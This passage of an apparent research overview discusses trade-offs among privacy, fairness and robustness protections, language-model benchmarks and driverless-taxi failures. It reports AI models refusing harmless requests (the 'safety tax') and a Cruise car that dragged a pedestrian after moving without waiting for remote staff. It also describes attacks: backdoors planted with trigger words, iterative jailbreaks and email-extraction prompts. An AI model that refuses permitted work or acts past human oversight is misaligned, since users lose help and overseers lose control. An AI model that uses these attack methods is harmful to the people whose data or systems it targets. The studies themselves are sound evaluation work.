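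Waheed and colleagues found some evidence that overfitting plays a role. They deliberately overfitted a model until it was 94% accurate on its training data and 77% accurate on new data. The stronger version of their membership attack was right 61% of the time on this model. The same attack did not work on a model they trained well on photographs of faces.

The predictions matched the literature in most cases, but this is weak evidence because the links came from the same literature. When links conflict, an expert has to decide which one matters most, and could choose the one that fits a known result. Duddu and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework shows correlation rather than causation.

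### Two predictions put to the test

A better test is to predict effects that nobody has measured yet. Duddu and colleagues did this for two effects, chosen because they already had the software. In both experiments, small neural networks used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

One prediction was that training for equal treatment would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output. The researchers trained a second network to guess race and sex from the main model's income predictions, and trained the main model to make those guesses fail. An attacker who saw only the main model's output then tried to reconstruct what the person had entered. A higher reconstruction error means a less successful attack.

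| Measure | Ordinary model | Model trained for equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| Lower selection rate as a share of the higher, by race | 46.5% | 93.7% |
| Lower selection rate as a share of the higher, by sex | 29.7% | 90.5% |
| Attacker's error with 10 attributes per person | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Attacker's error with 20 attributes | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Attacker's error with 30 attributes | 0.95 | 0.94 |

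With 10 attributes, equity and privacy improved together, as the researchers had predicted. Accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points, however, so part of the gain in privacy may reflect less informative predictions. With 20 or more attributes the benefit disappeared, which they had also predicted, since a longer record is harder to reconstruct anyway.

The other prediction was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. Using only the explanations, an attacker had to tell whether women made up 50% or some other share of the training records. This could reveal, for instance, who a company's customers are. For most shares, the attacker did better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the alternative was 10% women, the results depended strongly on the size of the model. The attacker was right 48 to 53% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, when the model had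 5,762 parameters (adjustable numbers), and 70 to 74% of the time when it had 733,314. All the models were about equally accurate, so accuracy does not explain the difference.

The researchers had also predicted that more attributes per person would make this attack harder, but their results make this doubtful. The attacker's success fell from 65–81% with 15 attributes to 50–60% with 35, but it was 70–74% against a network that seems to have used all 42. A network of the shape they describe has 733,314 parameters only if it takes all 42 attributes as input. The main result, that explanations can reveal facts about the training data as a whole, does not depend on this prediction.

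### The same protection on different data

Waheed and colleagues built Amulet, a software library that makes such experiments easier to repeat. It contains attacks, protections and measurements for eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. None of the 11 earlier libraries they examined let a developer test a protection against risks it was not designed to address.

Duddu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker guess a person's race or sex from a model's output. In 2023, two links in the survey had suggested that it would make guessing harder, but they expected another link to decide the result. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points for both traits. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one setting but fell back to 68% at a stronger one, and accuracy for sex hardly changed. The uncertainty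 for race was about as large as the rise. The experiment therefore gives no consistent evidence of an effect in either direction.

Adversarial training seemed to make a model easier to copy. An attacker who trains a copy on the model's answers wants the two to agree as often as possible. For photographs of faces, agreement rose from 88% with the mildest adversarial training to almost 100% with the strongest. But the original model's accuracy fell from 81% to 66%, so the attacker got a nearly perfect copy of a worse model. A supplier who looked only at agreement would overestimate the loss from copying.

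The clearest case of one protection helping another comes from a language model with 3 billion parameters. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training texts that contain a nonsense word and carry a false label. The trained model then gives any text containing that word the label the attacker wants. Waheed and colleagues planted different numbers of these texts among about 67,000 training texts and trained the model with and without differential privacy.

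| Planted texts | Attack succeeds, ordinary training | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | Almost 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated an attack that used 67 planted texts but did nothing against one that used 3,367, so a developer who tested only one of these sizes would misjudge the defence. Private training reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points with ε = 8 and by almost 8 with ε = 1.

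The researchers connect this pattern to a theorem that the guarantee weakens as a group of records grows. But with 67 records and ε = 1, results could become e^67 times as likely under the theorem, which is effectively no limit. The protection against 67 texts must therefore come from the practical effect of clipping and noise, which a developer can discover only by testing. A filter designed to remove out-of-place words worked better against large attacks. It cut the success rate to about 8% however many texts the attacker planted, but lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

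### Using two protections together

A model in real use needs several protections at once, but Amulet cannot yet test two that both change the training process. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, looked for a way to predict which pairs work. They found that a later protection can ruin an earlier one by removing a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or by undoing the changes it made.

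Adversarial training can remove the watermark that a company uses to show its model was stolen. To create the watermark, the company adds odd examples with deliberately wrong labels to its training data. If a suspected copy gives the same wrong answers, the company has evidence of theft. This is the same method as a backdoor attack, so it works only if the model can learn backdoors, and adversarial training suppresses the influence of such examples. The company can keep both protections by making the changes in its watermark examples larger than those that adversarial training covers.

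A simpler rule holds that two protections are compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). The researchers scored both rules by balanced accuracy, the average of a rule's accuracy on pairs that work together and its accuracy on pairs that don't. Guessing scores 50%. On eight pairs from earlier studies, the simpler rule scored 40% and the researchers' rule 90%. On 30 pairs they tested themselves, the scores were 36% and 86%. The simpler rule did worse than guessing, so developers should not rely on it. But eight pairs is a small sample, and the tests covered only classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

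Researchers don't yet have a general answer on whether some pairs of protections conflict. For these pairs, the outcome depends more on how the developer combines the protections than on which two they are. One earlier study found that adversarial training and differential privacy together made a model worse on new data. Other researchers combined them successfully by changing the training objective or by training on public data first.

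### Conflicting demands on what a model must ignore

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead trace the conflicts to the goals themselves. They argue that each goal requires a model's output to stay the same under certain changes. For fairness, the output should not change with a person's protected group. For privacy, adding or removing one record should make little difference to the model. For robustness, the model must keep performing when it moves to another hospital, and to be understandable, it should respond only to relevant facts. A model can become more accurate, however, by using anything that helps to predict the outcome. The goals conflict when information that is useful for one is forbidden by another.

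The researchers propose modeling cause and effect so that developers can block some influences on a prediction and keep others. They illustrate this with a model that predicts which of 6,000 simulated patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects patients' laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason for predictions to differ. It also affects their type of insurance, which the researchers treat as an unfair stand-in for age. Hospitals differ in their policies, which affect returns, and in the marks their equipment leaves on images, which do not.

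Each standard method solved one problem but made others worse. Adding noise to all the data reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still work out the type of insurance from the laboratory results. A penalty for unequal predictions reduced the influence of both insurance and the laboratory results. A model that used only the laboratory results and the hospital performed best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method, which used partial causal knowledge and data from more hospitals, performed best at a hospital outside the training data.

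This is a good illustration but weak evidence, as Binkyte and colleagues partly admit. They invented the causes and then gave them to the winning model. Their explainability score measured how much a model relied on the permitted facts, so a model that used only those facts was bound to score 100%. They measured privacy by how well an attacker could guess the type of insurance, so the same step improved both fairness and privacy. They did not test membership inference, where they expect formal methods such as differential privacy to do better. Only the winning model received the hospital's identity directly, which may explain part of its accuracy.

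Real developers also have to find out what causes what. A doctor could explain that intensive care had saved the pneumonia patients with asthma, but nobody may know the causes behind thousands of other variables. A wrong assumption could lead developers to remove useful information or keep a harmful proxy. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts will remain even when the causes are clear. For example, establishing a causal link between age and illness does not settle whether an insurer may use it.

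The two accounts are compatible, since a model that relies on real causes has less need to memorise individual records. But the memorisation account is little help in judging whether insurance is a fair basis for a prediction, and developers cannot use the causal account to work out how much noise to add.

### From small classifiers to language models

Most of the evidence for these side effects comes from classifiers with far fewer parameters than a modern language model. Language models can also fail in ways that classifiers cannot, such as repeating a patient's letter word for word or inventing a diagnosis. In 2023, Duddu and colleagues proposed overfitting and memorisation as causes of the side effects. Language models usually overfit little but still memorise text, especially text that occurs many times, so memorisation seems more likely to apply to them.

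Google trained a language model with 1 billion parameters under differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued them as in the original. They found no memorised passages, whereas all earlier models in the same family had memorised some.

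The guarantee applies to each sequence, but one person may appear in many sequences. Some documents could also enter the data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The simple bound rises from e^2 ≈ 7 for one copy to e^14 ≈ 1.2 million for seven. The test for memorised passages is therefore important evidence alongside the guarantee.

This privacy protection made VaultGemma much less useful. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without the protection and 6% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Sinha and colleagues put its overall usefulness at the level of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

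Private models state more falsehoods, and may also know less. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against the original article. They first trained a 6-billion-parameter model on articles it had not seen before.

| Training | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
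|---|---|---|
| No training on the new articles | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary training | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private training, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private training, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The model showed no measurable gain on AI topics with ε = 8, even though that is already a weak privacy guarantee. Human raters who checked 30 of the topics also found fewer supported claims from the private model. Their check matters because the automatic checker often disagreed with them about individual claims.

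VaultGemma also did worse. On science topics, 39.5% of its claims had support, compared with 50.4% for the similar model without privacy protection. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although these articles did not exist when it was trained. No comparison fully isolates the effect of privacy, because the non-private model trained on the same data had twice as many parameters. But VaultGemma scored below all three non-private models from its family on every set of topics.

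Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also used invented countries and capitals to test how often a fact must occur before a small model learns it. Without privacy protection, a fact had to occur only once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it had to occur 60 times per pass. With ε = 13 or less, the model did not learn facts that occurred 900 times in total. These thresholds probably do not apply to VaultGemma, because it combined about 500,000 sequences in each training step, which made the noise matter less. VaultGemma learned some facts despite a stricter privacy budget. As with the rare groups in small classifiers, private training makes models worse at learning whatever is rare in the data, which for a hospital might be the correct dose for an uncommon disease.

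Protections that make language models refuse harmful requests, forget private data or express less bias have side effects. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in 32 protected models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 166 comparisons with the original models, another risk rose 83 times and fell 45 times, and 38 results were inconclusive. Some of these changes were very small, such as a rise of 2%. The researchers repeated the questioning but not the training, so they cannot tell whether training the same protection again would give the same result.

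Whether a protection increased or reduced another risk often depended on the model. One method for making models safer worsened one model's judgement of what is private by 28% but improved that of two others. To check whether any further training would have the same effect, the researchers took four cases in which a protection had increased another risk and trained the original model on mathematics problems instead. That risk fell in two cases and rose much less than with the protection in the other two. At least in these cases, the protection itself seems to have caused much of the harm. In five cases, the researchers could offset at least 35% of the harm by leaving certain parts of the model unchanged during training.

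Some side effects appeared only under attack. After researchers applied one safety method, a model answered direct requests for private information no more often than before. But when they tried to extract real email addresses by giving it other people's names and email addresses as examples, it revealed 60% more than the original model had. A supplier that tested only direct requests would have missed this increase.

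## A comparison of 121 language models on nine dimensions

In most of these experiments, researchers changed how a model learned. A hospital that buys a finished language model cannot do that, but it can send the model questions and score the answers. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used this method at the Qatar Computing Research Institute to evaluate 121 models with 46 tests. An earlier version (2025) covered more than 50 models.

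### How answers become scores

The 46 tests fall under nine dimensions. One test of hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as facts, has 4,326 short factual questions. One test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has 350 safe prompts that a cautious model may mistake for dangerous ones. In nearly all tests, the researchers gave each prompt to each model once and turned off the randomness in its answers.

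Fixed rules or AI models then grade the answers. The main grader, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, was also one of the 121 models, so some of the answers it graded were its own. As a check, the researchers regraded the whole set with a second model, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. The choice of grader therefore made little difference, although both graders may make some of the same errors.

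Most scores are the percentage of acceptable answers, but a few tests need a conversion. One fairness test uses Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between, say, a person's sex and the income a model predicts) to 1 (a perfect association). The score is 1 − V, so that higher is better. One privacy test measures the correlation r between the model's judgement of what is private and people's judgement. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the score is (r + 1)/2.

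The score for a dimension is the average of its test scores, and the overall score is the average of the nine dimension scores. For example, GPT-5 resisted 75.0%, 98.8% and 96.8% of the attacks in three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Its score for that dimension is therefore 90.2.

The tests share a scale, but points mean different things on different tests. A model whose answers about privacy are unrelated to people's views gets 50 out of 100 on the privacy test, while a model that answers no factual question correctly gets 0 on the factual test.

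### Which assurance factors the tests cover

Deniz and colleagues did not work from MITRE's list, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

| Dimension | What the tests check | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Correct facts, and summaries that stick to the source | Reliability |
| Over-refusal | Answers to harmless requests | Reliability |
| Safety alignment | Refusal of harmful requests | Safety |
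| Jailbreak robustness | Resistance to attempts to defeat the safeguards | Security |
| Code security | Weaknesses in the code that the model writes | Security |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on texts altered to mislead the model | Robustness |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Accuracy on unusual styles and typing errors | Robustness |
| Fairness and bias | Stereotypes, unequal predictions, neutrality about ideologies | Equity |
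| Model and data privacy | Leaks of personal data, judgement of what is private | Privacy |

The tests do not measure interpretability, directability or governability. These depend largely on the people and organisations around a model, and prompts alone cannot show whether a nurse could interrupt the model or a regulator could withdraw it. Some of the other dimensions are tested narrowly. The safety tests cover harmful text but not injuries, and all the tests are in English. Under fairness, a model loses points for stating a preference between ideologies or lifestyles, even if it treats all groups of people alike.

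These are the scores of five well-known models on four dimensions:

| Model | Overall | Hallucination | Over-refusal | Jailbreak robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 94.4 | 70.3 | 65.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 98.5 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 77.5 | 94.4 | 51.4 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.3 | 71.5 | 79.6 | 99.5 | 48.4 |

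A high over-refusal score means that the model refuses few harmless requests. The first three models are the smaller versions GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers last tested them in November and December 2025, and their makers have since released newer models. Anthropic has released several, most recently the one described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

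### Models that resist attacks refuse more harmless requests

Across the models, jailbreak robustness and the over-refusal score, which is higher for models that refuse fewer harmless requests, have a correlation of −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). Models that resist attacks better therefore tend to refuse more harmless requests, which Deniz and colleagues call a "safety tax". However, one score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other (0.39² ≈ 0.15). The correlation between safety alignment and the over-refusal score is weaker, at −0.22 (−0.40 to −0.02).

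These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if related models were independent. For example, five sizes of Qwen3.5 score between 98.6 and 99.5 on jailbreaks and between 78.4 and 79.6 on over-refusal. Their scores are probably this close because the models were trained similarly, so together they are closer to one observation than to five.

The over-refusal score also depends heavily on one of its four tests, which uses safe prompts that come close to dangerous subjects. GPT-oss-120B answered 15% of the prompts in this test, but between 87% and 96% in the other three. Claude 3.5 refused one in three harmless prompts on average, but 80% in this test and far fewer in the others. Ordinary users, who ask few such borderline questions, would be refused far less often than the average suggests.

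More fundamentally, a correlation across models does not prove that improving one property harms the other. Companies differ in their data, methods and caution, and any of these could affect both scores. Comparing successive models from the same company removes some of these differences:

| Change of model | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal score | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 4.5 | 70.5 → 98.5 | 67.2 → 82.3 | 80.8 → 78.7 |
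| Gemini 2.5 to 3 | 49.7 → 70.3 | 90.4 → 94.4 | 58.9 → 65.1 |
| Grok 3 to 4 | 47.4 → 73.2 | 94.4 → 88.3 | 67.4 → 68.4 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 51.4 → 90.2 | 94.4 → 87.9 | 91.1 → 69.4 |

All four companies made their newer models harder to attack. Two of these models refuse more harmless requests than their predecessors and two refuse fewer, so the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests is common but avoidable.

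### Privacy and a single test of email addresses

The privacy score is almost unrelated to most of the others. Ignoring signs, its correlations with the other eight dimensions average 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21), and six of the eight are not statistically significant. The clearest exception is safety alignment, whose correlation with privacy is 0.38 (0.20 to 0.54), about as strong as the safety tax. The other seven average about 0.09, close to the 0.07 that chance would produce with 121 models. The correlation with safety alignment counts against Deniz and colleagues' conclusion that standard safety training does not address privacy.

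Researchers also pay less attention to privacy than to other dimensions. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified all 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing and found 9 on privacy, compared with 38 on truthfulness.

Deniz and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model in each of seven families. Privacy scores fell in six families, by amounts ranging from 0.2 points to 21.7 points (from GPT-4o to GPT-5), and rose slightly in the seventh, Grok. The researchers report this as evidence that privacy often, but not inevitably, gets worse as models become more capable.

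Almost all of GPT-5's fall comes from one test. The researchers tried to extract email addresses from a public collection of messages from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. GPT-4o passed about 96% of the time and GPT-5 about 10%. This test makes up a quarter of the privacy score, so it accounts for 21.6 of the 21.7 points lost. On the other three privacy tests, GPT-4o averages 89.4 and GPT-5 averages 89.1.

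The drop therefore shows a specific weakness, but its cause is unclear. GPT-5 may have memorised more addresses, or GPT-4o may have known them too but refused to give them. A capable model can also guess an address from a person's name and the company's usual format, especially when the test begins with five examples. Differential privacy would not prevent such guesses.

The result also depends on which models one compares. In the Llama family, the privacy score fell by 13.5 points from a small Llama 3.2 model (3 billion parameters) to a much larger Llama 4 model. The same Llama 4 model shows no decline from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (74.4 and 74.5). Gemini 3 and Gemma 4 both scored higher than the models they replaced, but the seven comparisons include neither change.

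### How the ranking changes with the use

A buyer will care more about some dimensions than others. Deniz and colleagues therefore used six sets of weights to rank the 15 models with the best overall scores. In each ranking, a model's score is the weighted average of its nine dimension scores. The healthcare set, for example, gives more weight to hallucination, privacy and safety, while the set for a customer chatbot gives more to fairness, over-refusal and tolerance of unusual wording.

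| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderation | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |

Four models came first under at least one set of weights, and GPT-4o moved 13 places between research and code assistance. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, as the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.455, so about 27% of pairs changed order ((1 − 0.455)/2 ≈ 0.27). Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so on average about 29 pairs swap when a buyer switches from one set of weights to another.

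The researchers chose the weights themselves, and other weights would give other rankings. To test the effect of this choice, they drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. One of the four models with the highest overall scores ranked first in 82% of the draws, and eight models ranked first at least once. The tests therefore separate strong models from weak ones quite well, but which model is best depends on how much weight each dimension is given.

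Some of the leads are also too small to rely on. Under the healthcare weights, Claude 4.5 beats GPT-5 by 0.4 points. GPT-4o's first place for research depends on the Enron test. Without that test, GPT-5 would overtake GPT-4o if privacy counted for more than about 11% of the total. Privacy has that share under equal weights and a larger one under the research weights.

The choice of model can depend on which dimensions matter for its use. Suppose a clinic wants a public chatbot that handles patients' details, and cares only about privacy and jailbreak robustness. Claude 4.5 averages 88.6 on these ((78.7 + 98.5)/2) and GPT-5 averages 79.8. A library that wants a tool for looking up facts might care only about hallucination and over-refusal, on which GPT-5 averages 85.9 and Claude 4.5 averages 81.6.

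A buyer who cares about all four would choose Claude 4.5 if the first two make up more than about a third of the total weight, and GPT-5 otherwise. Leaving out the Enron test would cut Claude's lead for the clinic from 8.8 points to about 4.

However, the tests are the same whatever the weights, so the hallucination score used for healthcare still comes from trivia, celebrity biographies and news summaries rather than patients' records. An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Gemini 3 resisted 96% of jailbreaks that disguise a request in code but only 20% of those in which another AI model keeps rewriting the request to find a version that works, and an attacker needs only the second kind. The clinic could use the scores to draw up a shortlist, but it would still have to test those models on its own tasks.

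### Does safety training make a model less useful?

Experiments that change only one model's training are better evidence on this question than comparisons between companies. OpenAI ran such an experiment after noticing how much refusals depended on wording. Its model o3 gave full technical details when a question about setting off a firework charge was worded like an engineering problem. It refused when the user bluntly asked how to light the charge from a distance, although both questions called for the same information.

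Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. One version learned to refuse dangerous requests. The other learned to give as much help as the safety rules allow, with a reward of

r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to look for a useful answer that is still safe.

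People judged the answers to 2,000 real requests about illicit behaviour without knowing which version had produced them. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, with ties in the rest. The new version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce the loss of helpfulness from safety training by changing the method. OpenAI did not include a version without safety training, so the result doesn't show that the loss is zero. In separate automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where the new version offered warnings and safe alternatives instead of a bare refusal. The gain was small on harmless requests, the ones that matter for over-refusal.

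The order of training can affect a model's general performance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training models to refuse both dangerous questions and questions they cannot answer. Models that learned the safety refusals first became substantially worse at general tasks, while the reverse order largely avoided this decline.

Deniz and colleagues also found that models with the same starting point can score very differently after different training. A version of Llama 3.1 trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 2.6 on adversarial robustness, compared with 56.9 for the ordinary version. They attribute the low score to a training method that makes the model overconfident and therefore easy to mislead. But the questions have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score between 33 and 50. A score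 of 2.6 suggests that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the length limit.

### Newer models and their filters

Figures for newer models show both a trade-off and a way to avoid it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1, gives results for several models with and without the system prompt of the company's public chatbot, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

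| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

Each row shows the same model, so the instructions in the prompt made it both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Across different models, more refusals of harmless requests don't consistently go with greater safety. With the prompt, for example, Sonnet 5 refuses more harmless requests than Fable 5.1 but is no safer.

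Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 requests on these sensitive subjects is harmful, the prompt for Fable 5.1 prevents about 5 harmful answers and causes about 340 needless refusals per 100,000 requests. If half are harmful, it prevents about 2,430 harmful answers and causes 170 needless refusals.

These figures also leave out the filters that Anthropic puts around its strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said at the launch of Fable 5 in June that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They triggered almost every time for some users, such as the testing company Vals AI, which had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A product can therefore refuse many harmless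 requests even if its underlying model refuses almost none.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. Anthropic accepted some of the risk that the blocks had covered, but kept them for research that could also be used to make weapons. The cybersecurity filters are better evidence that a developer can allow more legitimate work without weakening protection. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's and resisted an automated attacker about as well.

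Newer models don't always improve on every measure. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A buyer who sees only the result for malicious requests cannot tell whether the developer taught the model to recognise attacks or just to refuse more often.

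## Driverless taxis that stop, move or wait for help

A chatbot that refuses a harmless request leaves its user without an answer, but a driverless taxi that stops driving is still in the road. Both moving and standing still have caused harm in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tried to pull over with a woman trapped underneath it. In December 2025, a power cut left cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, waiting at dark traffic lights for a person to confirm that they could go.

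### The Cruise collision

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise collision from two reports that the company commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

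| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, and braking at once would still avoid her |
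| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The software had lost track of the woman before the impact. It braked because something occupied the road ahead, then recorded a collision with the side of the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. Exponent also found that the software had the car's own location wrong, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software then left the traffic lane, as its rule for a minor collision required. The car could have driven up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because a wheel was spinning against the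 woman's body. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no failed part and no software fault in the narrow sense. The system worked as designed, but in a situation its designers had not planned for, so the failure was one of robustness rather than reliability. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could not have prevented the dragging because the software did not wait for them. Koopman found no sign that they or Cruise called the emergency services, but a bystander did. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash.

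### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the state that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. A standard from the engineering society SAE describes it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman points out that the name promises too much, since nothing in the definition requires the risk to be the lowest possible. Where a car should stop, and whether it should stop at all, depends on the scene. These examples are illustrations:

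| Scene | If the car stays where it is | If the car moves |
|---|---|---|
| A tyre bursts on a fast road | Another car may hit it from behind | It can reach the hard shoulder |
| Someone may be under the car | Rescuers can reach the person | It may crush or drag the person |
| An ambulance is behind it in a narrow street | It delays the ambulance | It can clear the way at the next corner |
| The traffic lights at a junction are dark | It blocks the junction | It must judge whose turn it is |

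A rule that always favours one column will fail in some of these scenes. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers made their cars quick to leave the traffic lane because the public had criticised the company for cars that stalled and blocked streets. If so, a change that reduced one risk increased another. He proposes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. This only works if the staff respond. In this case ten seconds might well have been enough, since the staff had pictures and sound within five seconds, and the lane would have been blocked for ten seconds longer.

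### The power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars recognised the dark traffic lights and treated them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But sometimes the software sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a backlog of requests built up.

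Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to fetch the car in up to 64 cases. The 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so they overstate the problem at dark lights.

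According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and one was in the way at the substation fire. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because a company can stop taking bookings much faster than it can clear its cars off the streets.

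Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, while the city had records of at least four and thought the true number was higher. Neither Waymo nor the city can say how much of the delay across the city the cars caused and how much the power cut caused.

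Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

### Why help runs out

A request for confirmation protects a single car well, but the protection depends on how many other cars are sending requests. In an invented example, 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take half a minute to answer a request and so can answer 40 a minute between them. On a normal day each car needs help once every 40 minutes, so 20 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits for a free worker.

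In a power cut, each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, 80 requests would arrive each minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. If a car waits W minutes on average for its answer, it sends one request every 10 + W minutes, so

800/(10 + W) = 40, which gives W = 10.

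At any moment, half the fleet is standing at a junction.

| Change to the example | Average wait |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 minutes |
| Twice as many cars, same staff | 30 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | About 1 minute |
| Cars need help half as often | About 1 minute |

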